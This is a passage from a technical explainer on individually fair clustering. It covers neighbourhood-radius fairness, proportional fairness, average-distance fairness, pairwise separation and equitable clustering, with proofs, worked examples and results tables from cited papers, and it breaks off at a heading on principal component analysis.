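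4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates remain.

On the road above, the algorithm places the first centre at 0. It then removes both people there and the person at −100, whose radius is exactly the 100 km to that centre. It places the next centre at 1, removes everyone else, and stops with two centres and a factor of 1.

The proof has two parts. First, the algorithm never places more than *k* centres. A candidate who remains after step 3 is farther from the existing centre than the sum of their two radii, so the balls around any two centres do not overlap. Each ball holds at least *n*/*k* of the *n* people, so there are at most *k* balls.

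Second, everyone has a centre within twice their radius. The algorithm removes person *i* only when some centre *s* satisfies *d*(*i*, *s*) ≤ NR(*i*) + NR(*s*). When the algorithm chose *s*, person *i* was still a candidate and *s* had the smallest radius of all candidates, so NR(*s*) ≤ NR(*i*). Therefore *d*(*i*, *s*) is at most 2 NR(*i*).

The algorithm is older than the fairness rule. Bajpai, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Priority k-Center*, trace it to a 1987 paper by Plesník on a problem in which every client has their own target radius. They suggest thinking of the radius as the client's speed, so that the aim is to minimise the longest travel time rather than the longest distance.

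No algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 for every distance measure. For example, twelve people could be at the corners of three squares that have sides of length 1 and are far apart, with four centres to place. Here *n*/*k* is 3, so each person's radius is 1, which is just enough to include them and the people at the two adjacent corners. At least one square gets no more than one centre. If people can travel only along the sides, the person at the corner opposite that centre is at distance 2, twice their radius. If they can cut across the square, the distance is √2, or about 1.41. For straight-line distance, Jung and colleagues therefore show only that the best factor an algorithm can always guarantee is between √2 and 2. On a line, factor 1 is always possible.

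Particular data may allow a better factor than 2, but finding the best one is intractable in general. Jung and colleagues prove that even deciding whether factor 1 is possible is NP-complete. They start from the dominating set problem, which is to decide whether a network has *k* nodes such that every other node is next to one of them. They attach two extra nodes to each node and add enough separate squares to make the average cluster size 3. Every original node then has radius 1. Each square needs two centres, which leaves *k* for the original network, and these achieve factor 1 only if the network has a dominating set of size *k*.

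However, the greedy algorithm's factor is at most four times the optimum, because no placement has a factor below 1/2. In any placement, some centre must serve at least *n*/*k* people. If the farthest of them is at distance *D* from the centre, all of them are within 2*D* of that person, so that person's radius is at most 2*D*. Their distance from the centre is therefore at least half their radius.

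### Tests on two American counties

Jung and colleagues placed 100 centres among 537,514 addresses in Fairfax County, Virginia, and another 100 among 370,776 addresses in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh. They modified the greedy algorithm to search for the smallest factor between 1 and 2 at which it needs no more than 100 centres. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation in the number of addresses per centre; a lower value means a more even load.

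| County and method | Fairness factor | Average distance (m) | Longest distance (m) | Spread of load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairfax, fair method | 1.34 | 1,374 | 10,003 | 1,032 |
| Fairfax, k-means | 1.46 | 1,217 | 5,662 | 1,344 |
| Fairfax, k-median | 1.80 | 1,393 | 6,447 | 1,630 |
| Fairfax, k-center | 2.58 | 1,676 | 2,926 | 2,758 |
| Allegheny, fair method | 1.34 | 1,903 | 11,616 | 1,697 |
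| Allegheny, k-means | 1.57 | 1,632 | 6,184 | 2,274 |
| Allegheny, k-median | 1.91 | 1,841 | 7,836 | 1,923 |
| Allegheny, k-center | 2.68 | 2,272 | 3,815 | 5,691 |

The fair method put more centres in dense areas than the other methods did. Compared with k-means, it raised the average distance by 13% in Fairfax and 17% in Allegheny, and the longest distance by 77% and 88%. The increase in the longest distance affected only a few residents, who live in sparse areas. The load was spread more evenly across centres, although the rule doesn't require this.

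K-means does fairly well on the fairness factor even though it doesn't optimize for it, and on these maps the rule does only modestly better than k-means. The gap between the rule and k-center is much larger, because k-center ignores density. The results also depend on straight-line distances between addresses. Jung and colleagues suggest that transit times would describe a neighbourhood better, partly because people in dense, poor districts are less likely to have a car.

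### Controlling the total cost as well

Sets of centres with the same fairness factor can have very different total distances, and a planner will usually want the set with the smallest total distance that satisfies the rule. Even finding a set that satisfies the rule exactly is intractable, so researchers relax both requirements and prove *bicriteria guarantees*. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering* (Vakilian and Yalçıner, 2021) defines the standard form. A (β, γ) guarantee means that the clustering objective is at most β times that of the best solution satisfying everyone's original radius, and that everyone has a centre within γ times that radius.

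For k-median, Mahabadi and Vakilian proved a guarantee of (84, 7) in 2020. A year later Chakrabarty and Negahbani proved (8, 8), and Vakilian and Yalçıner proved (7.081 + ε, 3), where ε can be arbitrarily small. In 2026, Wu, Feng and Wang proved (1 + ε, 2 + ε), but only for certain spaces, such as the ordinary plane.

Vakilian and Yalçıner get the radius factor of 3 by turning neighbourhood fairness into a quota for centres, as in the diverse-centres rule, with regions of the data in place of sexes or ethnicities. They first run a version of the greedy algorithm and keep the non-overlapping balls it finds, which they call critical regions. They then look for a set of centres that has a low clustering objective and at least one centre in each region. Any solution that satisfies the original radii must already have a centre in every region, because the person in the middle of the region needs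 one there, so this requirement excludes none of the solutions in the comparison. For any person *i*, the middle of some region lies within 2 NR(*i*), and that region has a radius of at most NR(*i*) and contains a centre, so *i* is within 3 NR(*i*) of a centre.

These early methods were slow and, according to Bateni and colleagues, had been tested on samples of at most 1,000 points. Their algorithm, for k-means, also starts with non-overlapping balls that must each keep a centre, but it improves the solution by local search. It picks a random point, favouring points far from every centre, and tries replacing an existing centre with it. It accepts the swap if the k-means objective falls and every ball still has a centre. The algorithm processed 600,000 points in under two hours, whereas earlier methods processed between 4,000 and 25,000 in one hour.

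Each ball has three times the neighbourhood radius of the point it belongs to, which leads to a radius factor of 6. The cost factor is constant but large, because the proof guarantees that the swaps reduce the cost only while the cost exceeds 2,000 times the optimum. The algorithm had lower costs than its competitors in tests, so the proof is a poor guide to its usual performance.

Computing the neighbourhood radii can be slow, and Jung and colleagues report that it took up most of their running time. *A Subquadratic Time Approximation Algorithm for Individually Fair k-Center* (2024) gives a procedure that avoids comparing every pair of points.

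### Facilities that cost money to open

In the *facility location* problem, the number of centres is not fixed. Each possible site has an opening cost, and the aim is to minimise the sum of the opening costs and the distances from clients to their nearest open facility. In the individually fair version, each client must also have an open facility within a given radius. Dabas and colleagues (2026) refuted a claimed guarantee of (2, 1) for this problem and determined how much the radii must be enlarged.

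For any radius factor below 3, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee a constant cost factor unless P = NP. The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Each set becomes a facility and each element becomes a pair of clients. A client is at distance 1 from the facilities whose sets contain its element and at distance 3 from the rest, and every radius is 1. Opening costs are high enough to dominate the total.

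If every client has an open facility at a distance below 3, that distance must be 1, so the sets chosen as facilities contain every element. An algorithm that kept the total cost within a constant factor of the minimum would therefore find a cover within about the same factor of the smallest one. Earlier work showed that no efficient algorithm can find such a cover unless P = NP.

At a radius factor of 3 the obstacle disappears, and Dabas and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee of (1.725, 3). It solves a linear program that can open fractions of facilities but can assign clients only to facilities within their radius. It then selects some clients as representatives and opens one facility near each. Any other client can reach an open facility in three steps, each no longer than the client's radius: to a facility near both the client and its representative, to the representative,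 and to the facility opened near it.

Dabas and colleagues tested the algorithm on US census and Portuguese bank records, with 1,000 clients and 200 or 400 possible sites. When each client had its own radius, the algorithm put over 99.8% of them within that radius, and the worst-placed client was at 1.47 times its radius. The cost was on average less than 2% above a lower bound on the optimum. A simpler greedy algorithm put every client within its radius, with a cost about 1.5% above the bound. So the hardness result applies to contrived data, and on these records every client's radius could be met with almost no increase in cost.

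Tightening the radii did raise the clustering cost. In one set of tests, narrowing the neighbourhood from a client's 100 nearest clients to the nearest seven increased the lower bound on the cost by 39% to 43%. A third method, whose guarantee of (3, 3) holds only if all radii are equal, left more than a fifth of the clients with no centre within their radius. One of them was 216 times the permitted distance from its nearest centre.

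### Leaving out outliers

A mistaken or very unusual record usually has a large neighbourhood radius, so the rule is easy to satisfy for that record. But its squared distance can dominate the k-means cost and pull a centre away from everyone else. Maity, Das and Dasgupta (2025), in *Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers*, give the example of a bank that offers the same loans to every customer in a cluster. A few customers with abnormal spending, or a few data errors, can change the offer for all the others.

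Their algorithm first drops the *m* records with the largest radii among those it is still trying to cover, where the analyst chooses *m*. It then runs the local search of Bateni and colleagues, dropping further records that lie far from every centre. On about 40,000 census records with ten centres, this reduced the k-means objective from 61,400 to about 45,000 and the worst ratio of distance to radius from 1.4 to 1.2. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the objective excludes the discarded records. The method replaces a slower one they described in *Linear Programming based Approximation to Individually Fair k-Clustering with Outliers* (Maity, Das and Dasgupta, 2024).

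Maity and colleagues also prove a limit, which the 2024 method lacked, on how many records the new algorithm can discard. But with the settings in their tests (*m* = 400, ten centres and a precision setting of 0.0001), the limit is more than 40 million, a thousand times the number of records. In practice, the algorithm discarded between 463 and 905 records from each of the two data sets of this size.

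Discarding an erroneous record harms nobody, but discarding a real person's record removes a guarantee that was meant to protect them. People with large radii, such as remote residents or applicants with unusual careers, are by definition those with the fewest others near them. Analysts who use such a method should therefore check whose records it discards.

### Proportional fairness

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rule about groups of people who could do better together. Suppose a city is building three parks. A third of the residents live in a large suburb, and the rest are split equally between two small, dense districts that are close to each other but far from the suburb. K-median and k-means put two parks in the suburb, where distances are long, and leave the dense districts to share the third. The residents of each district could object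 that they make up a third of the population and would be better off with a park of their own.

*Proportional fairness* rules out such objections. It requires that no *n*/*k* people would all be closer to one and the same unchosen centre than to their nearest chosen one. In the approximate version, a set of centres *W* is ρ-proportionally fair if there is no group of at least *n*/*k* people and no unchosen site *c* such that

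$$\rho\, d(i,c) < d(i,W)\quad\text{for every member } i \text{ of the group}$$

At ρ = 2, for example, a group can object only if a new centre would more than halve the distance for every member.

The exact rule is sometimes impossible to satisfy. In an example by Chen and colleagues, three people and three possible sites have these distances:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
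| Person A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person C | 1 | 2 | 4 |

There are two such areas, far apart. The six people share three centres, so any two of them may object. One of the areas gets at most one centre. If that centre is at site 1, A and B can both halve their distance by moving to site 3. If it is at either of the other sites, another pair can do the same, so no solution has a factor below 2.

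Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Capture, grows a ball around every possible site at the same speed. When a ball contains *n*/*k* people who do not yet have a centre, the algorithm opens a centre at that ball's site and removes those people. Balls around open centres keep growing and remove anyone they reach.

This guarantees a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Take any group of *n*/*k* people and any unopened site *c*, and let *R* be the distance from *c* to the farthest member, *i*₁. By the time the balls reach radius *R*, the algorithm must have removed some member *i*₂, because otherwise it would have opened *c*. So *i*₂ has a centre within *R*. The path from *i*₁ to that centre through *c* and *i*₂ has length at most 2*R* + *d*(*i*₂, *c*). If *t* is *d*(*i*₂, *c*)/*R*, moving to *c* shortens the distance for *i*₂ by a factor of at most 1/*t*, and for *i*₁ by a factor of at most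 2 + *t*. The smaller of these factors is never more than 1 + √2, the value at which they are equal.

For seven years nobody could narrow the gap between 2 and 2.41 for general distance measures. In June 2026 Cookson, Deltl and Oh, in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, used a computer search to find a case in which no solution has a factor below 2.1508. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026), published in August, includes a proof by ChatGPT that a factor of 2 is always possible when every person's own location is a possible site. This settles the question for such data, because earlier examples had shown that no lower factor can be guaranteed.

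The proof first spreads fractions of centres over the sites so that no group has grounds to object. It then turns the fractions into whole centres much as Jung and colleagues' greedy algorithm does, by choosing people with non-overlapping balls, smallest first. Nobody yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can find these centres.

### Why the two guarantees nearly coincide

Neighbourhood fairness is a guarantee for each person, while proportional fairness is for each large group. Kellerhals and Peters (2023) prove in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* that each implies the other up to a small constant factor if a centre can be placed at any person's location.

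Start with centres *W* that are α-proportionally fair, and take any person *j*. At least *n*/*k* people live within *j*'s neighbourhood radius, and *j*'s own location is a possible site. These people cannot all be more than α times closer to *j* than to their nearest centre, or they would have a valid objection. So at least one of them, *i*, satisfies *d*(*i*, *W*) ≤ α *d*(*i*, *j*). Going from *j* to *i* and on to *i*'s centre gives

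$$d(j,W)\le d(j,i)+d(i,W)\le(1+\alpha)\,d(i,j)\le(1+\alpha)\,NR(j)$$

The fairness factor is therefore at most 1 + α.

For the other direction, suppose everyone has a centre within β times their radius. Take any group of at least *n*/*k* people and any unchosen site *c*, and let *i* be the member farthest from *c*. Every other member is within 2*d*(*i*, *c*) of *i*, going by way of *c*, so *i*'s radius is at most 2*d*(*i*, *c*). Hence

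$$d(i,W)\le\beta\,NR(i)\le 2\beta\,d(i,c)$$

Moving to *c* would shorten *i*'s distance by a factor of at most 2β, so the centres are 2β-proportionally fair. If centres can go only where people live, *c* is somebody's location and the bound improves to 1 + β.

Kellerhals and Peters show by example that none of these constants can be lower. By the theorem, Jung and colleagues' greedy algorithm, which achieves factor 2 for neighbourhood fairness, is also 3-proportionally fair when centres go only where people live. Greedy Capture achieves factor 2 for neighbourhood fairness and 1 + √2 for proportional fairness at once, which is better than the theorem implies. The theorem also extends every bicriteria guarantee above for a fixed number of centres to proportional fairness, with a larger constant.

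### Protecting groups without naming them

A planner can therefore give large groups a guarantee without knowing what the groups are. Suppose 5,000 people all live within 1 km of one another in the county with 500,000 residents and 100 centres. Each has a neighbourhood radius of at most 1 km, so at factor 2 each has a centre within 2 km, whether or not they share an ethnicity or religion. Chen and colleagues note that if one of the dense districts in the parks example is home mainly to a protected group, proportional fairness protects that group even if the planner has no data on ethnicity.

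The guarantee also applies to records. With 20,000 job applications and 400 representatives, *n*/*k* is 50. At factor 2, the experienced applicant at the edge of a cluster of beginners would have a representative no more than twice as far from her as her 50th most similar application, counting her own. If many applicants closely resemble her, her representative would therefore be similar to her too.

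The guarantee is weak for people who have few others like them in the data. A group of 30 applicants with similar foreign qualifications is too small to be entitled to its own centre, so each member's radius must extend far enough to include 20 people from outside the group, who may be quite different. The rules also do not protect a large group whose members are spread throughout the data, as women usually are among job applicants. They do not restrict who shares a cluster with whom, so they can conflict with rules on group proportions.

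A large group whose members are close together may get fewer centres than its size suggests, even under neighbourhood fairness and proportional fairness. In *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023) imagine 10,000 people at one point, 1,000 at another, and 11 centres. Putting one centre at the first point and ten at the second satisfies both definitions, because everyone has a centre at distance zero. If the centres are hospitals, one of them serves 10,000 people. On a citizens' panel, the smaller group would get ten of the 11 seats.

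Aziz and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a group of ℓ times *n*/*k* people who are close together must have at least ℓ centres nearby. One algorithm for it gives each person a weight of *k*/*n* and gradually widens the distance at which people can count towards a centre. It opens a centre as soon as the people within reach have a combined weight of 1, then deducts 1 from their total. The 10,000 people have a combined weight of 10, which is enough for ten centres if there are enough sites near them, and the other 1,000 have enough for one. This algorithm needs no data on anyone's sex, ethnicity or religion either.

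## Treating similar people alike within a clustering

Individual fairness originally meant that similar people should get similar outcomes. This requires comparing people with each other, whereas neighbourhood fairness gives each person a guarantee without such comparisons. Researchers have applied the original idea to clustering in quite different ways.

Suppose Ana and Ben send an employer nearly identical job applications, and a clustering puts them in different clusters. *Average-distance fairness* allows this if each is in the cluster they most resemble. A *pairwise separation rule* allows it only with a small probability. *Equitable clustering* allows it only if Ana and Ben are about equally far from the applications that represent them. Papers describe all three rules as individual fairness, but a clustering can satisfy one and badly violate another.

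### Average-distance fairness

Kleindessner and colleagues count a person as fairly treated if, on average, she is at least as close to the other members of her own cluster as to the members of any other cluster. For person *i* in cluster *P*, this means that for every other cluster *Q*

$$\frac{1}{|P|-1}\sum_{j\in P} d(i,j)\ \le\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j\in Q} d(i,j)$$

A person alone in a cluster counts as fairly treated. The formula doesn't mention centres, so it applies to clusterings from any method.

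Under this rule, nobody would fit better, on average, in a different cluster. Later papers, starting with *Individual Preference Stability for Clustering* (2022), therefore call the rule *individual preference stability*. In *Scalable Algorithms for Individual Preference Stable Clustering*, Mosenzon (2024) describes a person who would fit better in another cluster as envious of that cluster.

Under this rule, an applicant with an unusual career can be far from everyone in her own cluster and still count as fairly treated, as long as every other cluster is even farther away. The rule also doesn't always keep similar people together. If four people have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the clusters {0, 1} and {2, 3} satisfy the rule for everyone, but they separate the people at 1 and 2, who are as alike as the people at 0 and 1.

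For a fixed number of clusters, a fair clustering may not exist. Kleindessner and colleagues show this with four points in a plane. Here is another such case, with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 9.8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 9.8 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

There are seven ways to divide four people into two clusters, and each treats somebody unfairly.

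- If A is alone, B is on average 8.4 from her own cluster but only 5 from A.
- If B or C is alone, A is on average 5.5 from her own cluster but only 5 from the person left out.
- If D is alone, B is on average 7.4 from her own cluster but only 7 from D.
- If A and D share a cluster, A is 6 from D but on average only 5 from B and C.
- If D shares a cluster with B or C, D is 7 from that person but on average only 6.5 from the other two.

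Moving an unfairly treated person to the cluster she is closest to can make other people unfairly treated, because the move changes the averages for everyone in both clusters. In tests, Kleindessner and colleagues could usually move very few people before this happened.

They also prove that deciding whether a fair clustering exists is NP-hard, even for two clusters and distances that obey the triangle inequality. The proof encodes a logical formula as a data set, with a point for every variable, every negated variable and every clause, plus four auxiliary points. The distances force each variable and its negation into different clusters. A clause is treated fairly only if its cluster contains at least one of the terms that would make the clause true. A fair clustering therefore gives a way to make the whole formula true, and finding such a way is a classic hard problem.

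The problem is easy when each person has a single number, such as an exam mark or a credit score. A fair clustering then always exists, and its clusters can be intervals. We only need to check the two people on either side of each border. Someone 3 points below the top person in her interval is exactly 3 points farther than that person from everyone in the higher clusters, while her average distance to her own cluster is at most 3 points greater. So if the top person is at least as close on average to her own cluster as to any higher one, the lower person is too.

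One algorithm starts with a single person in every cluster except the last. It moves a border up whenever the person just above it is on average closer to the cluster below. Borders never move back down, so the algorithm must eventually stop, and the resulting clustering is fair. This algorithm can be slow when there are many clusters, so Kleindessner and colleagues also give an exact method that takes time proportional to *n*³*k*. It builds the clustering up from solutions for smaller sets of people, and finds the fair clustering into intervals whose cluster sizes are nearest to given targets. A teacher who wants a certain distribution of grades could use it to set the grade boundaries.

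Kleindessner and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 German credit records, clustered by credit amount alone, with 50 clusters and a target of 20 people in each. In the results, the worst ratio is the largest value, across all people, of a person's average distance to their own cluster divided by their average distance to another cluster.

| Method | People treated unfairly | Worst ratio | Largest deviation from 20 people |
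| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal groups in order of amount | 101 | 2.60 | 0 |
| k-means | 18 | 1.26 | 10 |
| k-means++ (average of 100 runs) | 11 | 1.15 | 50 |
| Exact method | 0 | 1.00 | 8 |

K-means++ is k-means with a better way of choosing the starting centres. With only five clusters, one person was treated unfairly under k-means, compared with 105 under the equal groups.

Ordinary k-means also did fairly well on records with several features. On 1,000 US census records with six numerical features, k-means++ treated at most 90 people unfairly for any number of clusters up to 100, and its worst ratio never exceeded 1.4. Random assignment to 100 clusters treated 990 people unfairly, with a worst ratio of 4. Several other standard methods did much worse than k-means++. Kleindessner and colleagues had no proof that the k-means++ results would carry over to other data.

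The exact rule may be impossible to satisfy, so later work allows a point's average distance to its own cluster to be up to α times its average distance to any other cluster. *Constant Approximation for Individual Preference Stable Clustering* (2023) shows that a single value of α works for every data set, however large.

### Giving similar people similar odds

Any clustering that puts each person in exactly one cluster has to separate some close neighbours. Anderson, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering*, avoid this by making the assignment random. Each person *j* gets a probability distribution μⱼ over the centres, and similar people must get similar distributions:

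$$D(\mu_i,\mu_j)\le F(i,j)\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

This is Dwork and colleagues' condition with clusters as the outcomes. *D* can be the total variation distance or another measure. *F* limits how differently the algorithm may treat two people, and can be the distance already used for clustering or a separate measure chosen for fairness.

Across a border, the odds therefore change gradually from one cluster to the next.

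Like the group-fair method of Bera and colleagues, the algorithm keeps the centres of an ordinary clustering and changes only the assignment. It chooses the assignment probabilities that minimise the expected clustering objective while satisfying every inequality. This is a linear program if *D* is the total variation distance. The k-median guarantee is the same as for the group-fair method, a factor of ρ + 2, where ρ is the approximation factor of the ordinary clustering method. The proof moves probabilities instead of people to the nearest chosen centre. This may merge several outcomes into one, but merging never makes two distributions less alike, so the inequalities still hold.

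Some solution always exists, because giving everyone the same odds satisfies any *F*. But that solution may make people travel much farther. If *F* allows hardly any difference between the residents of two distant towns, many of them will have to travel to the other town, just as under strict group proportions. The extra travel that fairness requires therefore depends heavily on *F*.

Anderson and colleagues compared two choices of *F* on samples of 1,000 records. The strict one was the distance between two people, scaled so that the largest distance was 1, and applied to each person's 250 nearest neighbours. The lenient one divided the distance by the person's neighbourhood radius and imposed no limit on people outside that radius. They compared their method with soft k-means, which also assigns people by probabilities, after adjusting soft k-means to have the same clustering objective value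 (lower is better). With ten clusters of US census records, soft k-means violated 99% of the strict constraints and 8% of the lenient ones, while their method violated none. On samples of 80 records, the objective value of a fair solution was up to 1.5 times that of ordinary k-means under the strict measure and hardly any higher under the lenient one.

Ana and Ben may land in different clusters even if their distributions are identical. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for repeated decisions, such as a series of product recommendations, where differences even out over time. It is much less suitable for a one-time decision such as a job application.

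Brubach, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness, Semi-Supervised Learning, and More*, consider it a serious flaw that the definition can be satisfied even when similar people usually end up in different clusters. Suppose Ana and Ben are each equally likely to join any of 50 clusters. Their distributions are identical, so the rule is satisfied. But if the algorithm draws a cluster for each of them independently, they end up in different clusters 98% of the time.

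### Limiting the chance of separation

A pairwise separation rule limits that probability directly. Brubach, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2020), in *A Pairwise Fair and Community-preserving Approach to k-Center Clustering*, require that for every two people *u* and *v*

$$\Pr[u \text{ and } v \text{ are in different clusters}]\le\frac{d(u,v)}{\psi R}$$

Here *R* is the longest distance from anyone to their centre in an ordinary k-center solution, and the analyst chooses the constant ψ. If *R* is 10 km and ψ is 1, two people who live 1 km apart have at most a 10% chance of being put in different clusters. The rule doesn't limit this chance for people who live 10 km or more apart.

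The algorithm starts from the ordinary solution and processes its clusters one at a time.

1. Take the cluster's radius and add a random length from an exponential distribution with mean ψ*R*.
2. Put everyone within the enlarged radius into this cluster, unless an earlier cluster has already taken them.
3. Go on to the next cluster.

Because the radius follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it stops within the next *s* kilometres is at most *s*/(ψ*R*), however far it has already grown. The first cluster that takes at least one of *u* and *v* separates them only if its radius stops between their distances from the centre. By the triangle inequality, those distances differ by at most *d*(*u*, *v*), which gives the bound. However, some clusters become larger, and with *k* clusters the longest distance to a centre may grow by a factor proportional to log *k*.

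The same algorithm also limits how likely a community is to be split, even if nobody has identified that community. If no two people in a set are more than *D* apart, the set ends up in more than *t* clusters with probability at most (*D*/(ψ*R*))ᵗ. In the example above, a neighbourhood 2 km across has at most a 20% chance of being in more than one cluster and at most a 4% chance of being in more than two.

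Brubach and colleagues are concerned with voting districts and schools. They note that Austin, Texas, could have fit into two congressional districts but was divided among five, and its residents were a minority in each. In Boston, a lottery could send a dozen children from one street to a dozen different schools, so they couldn't share lifts or study together.

On 40 standard test problems, the ordinary algorithm sometimes divided a small community among six or more clusters. The random algorithm, with ψ = 1, divided every community among fewer than two clusters on average. Even a much smaller random extension, with a mean of *R*/16, reduced the worst separations on almost every problem and increased the distances only slightly.

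The rule suits cases where people benefit from being grouped with their neighbours, but it doesn't ensure that the cluster is good for them. Putting everyone in one cluster satisfies the rule perfectly. The algorithm may also assign someone who lives next to one centre to a different centre because an earlier cluster had already expanded to include her home.

Brubach and colleagues (2021) let the analyst set any limit on the chance that any given pair is separated, for k-median and k-means as well as k-center. Like Anderson and colleagues, they solve a linear program for each person's probabilities, but they then draw at random for everybody together, using a method by Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos. The method repeatedly picks a random centre and a random number between 0 and 1, and assigns to that centre every remaining person whose probability for it is at least that number, until nobody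 is left. People with identical probabilities always end up together. For other pairs, the chance of separation is at most twice the total variation distance between the two people's distributions, so it may be up to twice the analyst's limit. In return, the longest distance under k-center is at most three times the best solution's, however many clusters there are.

The shared draw also answers the objection to Anderson and colleagues' rule, at least for total variation distance. It leaves each person's assignment probabilities unchanged, so an analyst could apply it to the rule's distributions without raising the expected clustering objective.

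### Equal closeness to the centre

Two similar people may be in the same cluster, or in different ones, and have centres that represent them unequally well. Chakrabarti, Dickerson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Notion of Individually Fair Clustering*, give each person *j* a similarity set *S*ⱼ of people who count as similar to *j*. *Equitable clustering* requires

$$d(j,\varphi(j))\le\alpha\, d(j',\varphi(j'))\quad\text{for every } j' \text{ in } S_j$$

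At α = 2, nobody may be more than twice as far from their centre as any similar person is from theirs. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a website that bases its recommendations on a few representative users. A user might reasonably object if people with similar profiles got much better recommendations.

The smallest factor that can always be achieved is 2. The proof that 2 is achievable uses the two people who are farthest apart, at distance *D*, as the centres and assigns everyone to the *farther* of the two. A person's distances to the two centres add up to at least *D*, so the longer one is at least *D*/2, and it can't be more than *D*. Everyone's distance to their assigned centre is therefore within a factor of two of everyone else's. This solution is fair by this definition, but it is close to the worst clustering possible with those centres.

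The rule can demand such sacrifices in practice because the centres are themselves people. Suppose two couples live 100 km from each other, and the partners in each couple live 1 km apart. Ordinary k-center with two centres puts one at a partner's home in each couple, so nobody travels more than 1 km. But the partner who lives at the centre travels 0 km, and the other partner's 1 km is more than any multiple of 0. To satisfy the rule, the partner at the centre has to go to the other couple's centre, 100 km away. Giving one couple both centres doesn't help, since the other couple must then travel 100 km. The rule therefore makes the longest trip 100 times as long, and this ratio (the price of fairness) grows without limit as the couples move apart.

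Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that one representative may have to be represented by another, so long as everyone feels fairly treated. That is hard to defend for recommendations, because the site would give one user worse suggestions only to stop a similar user from being comparatively worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, which is that equality can improve when some people lose and nobody gains.

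A milder version of the rule compares each person with the average of their similarity set. This avoids the problem in this example if each person's set includes that person. The couple's average is then 0.5 km, and the partner who travels 1 km travels exactly twice that. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that the price of fairness stays bounded under the milder rule when everyone's similarity set extends equally far.

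An efficient algorithm exists for the strict rule when α is at least 2. If "similar" means within twice the radius of the ordinary k-center solution, the longest distance from any person to their assigned centre is at most ten times that in the best equitable solution. Where centres lie near each other, the algorithm assigns people who are very close to one of them to the nearest other centre, so that nobody has too great an advantage over their neighbours.

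*Representativity fairness*, which Deepak P and Abraham proposed in 2020, drops the similarity sets and compares everyone with everyone. Ideally, all people would be equally far from their cluster centres. This is rarely possible, so they measure how uneven the distances are, using the variance among other measures, and also record the longest distance. Their example is a single cluster of four points with two possible centres. The table gives the distance from each centre to the points:

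| Centre | To (5, 2) | To (1, 2) | To (2, 1) and to (2, 3) | Longest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2.5, 2) | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.12 each | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| (3, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 each | 2.00 | 1.71 |

K-means puts the centre at (2.5, 2), the average position. Moving it to (3, 2) brings it closer to the most distant point and reduces the variance by about three quarters, but takes it farther from the other three. If the points are job applications, three applicants get a less suitable representative so that the fourth can have a better one.

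A drawback of variance as a fairness measure is that it penalises unusually short distances to a centre as well as long ones. It can also be zero when everyone is equally badly represented, so Deepak P and Abraham track the average distance too. Using only the longest distance avoids both problems, but that is already the k-center objective, which would put the centre at (3, 2). Deepak P and Abraham's method is a compromise that adds terms for evenness to the k-means objective. In their tests, it improves representativity with only a small loss of clustering quality, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum distance for any particular person.

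### Hierarchical clustering

Some clustering methods produce a tree instead of a fixed number of clusters. Each person starts in their own cluster, and the algorithm merges clusters until one is left. Two people's *merge height* is the height in the tree at which they first share a cluster. An analyst can cut the tree at any height to get a coarse or fine clustering, so similar people should have a low merge height, which keeps them together even in fine clusterings.

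Maity and Das (2026) turn this into a two-part rule in *Individual Fairness in Hierarchical Clustering*. The merge height of any two people must be at least the distance between them. For each person and their few nearest neighbours, it must also be at most α times that distance, where α is the *slack*. With a slack of 2, two close neighbours who are 3 apart must share a cluster by height 6.

To see why this is difficult, suppose eight people live 1 km apart along a road, and each person's two nearest neighbours count. The people at the ends are 7 km apart, so the last merge must have a height of at least 7. That merge joins two clusters, and at least one pair of next-door neighbours must be split between them. They live 1 km apart but have a merge height of at least 7, so the slack is at least 7. For *n* people in a row, this lower bound is *n* − 1.

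Maity and Das state that a slack proportional to log *n* is enough for any data, but the row of people is a counterexample. The theorem they rely on limits how much random trees stretch each pair's distance on average, but any one tree can stretch some pair far more. They also state that the slack must be at least as large as the ratio between a person's distances to two mutual neighbours. This is false for three people whose pairwise distances are 1, 10 and 10, because a tree with merges at heights 1 and 10 represents those distances exactly, with a slack of 1.

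Their result about expander graphs does hold. These are networks in which each person has only a few direct links but every part is well connected to the rest. Each person's nearest neighbours are all at distance 1, so nothing looks unusual locally, yet the slack must grow in proportion to log *n*. An analyst therefore can't tell from each person's surroundings alone whether a fair tree exists.

Maity and Das also give an algorithm that rejects any merge that would break a neighbour's limit. Using each person's three nearest neighbours, they looked for the smallest slack at which the algorithm could complete a tree. On German credit records, this was 1.48 for 100 people and 1.68 for 1,000. On US census records, it rose from 2.91 for 100 people to 11.34 for 500. Another algorithm might find a better tree, so these figures are upper limits on the slack needed. But a slack of 11 is a poor guarantee,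 because two people can stay in separate clusters until the height is 11 times the distance between them.

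## Applying both kinds to learned representations and anomaly detection

The rules so far concern a person's cluster or its centre. Representation learning gives each person a new, shorter record instead. How much of the original the new record preserves matters to the person. So does whose records lie close to it, because later systems will probably treat nearby records alike. An anomaly detector gives each person a score, and an investigator, insurer or police officer then looks at the people with the highest scores.

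### Principal component analysis

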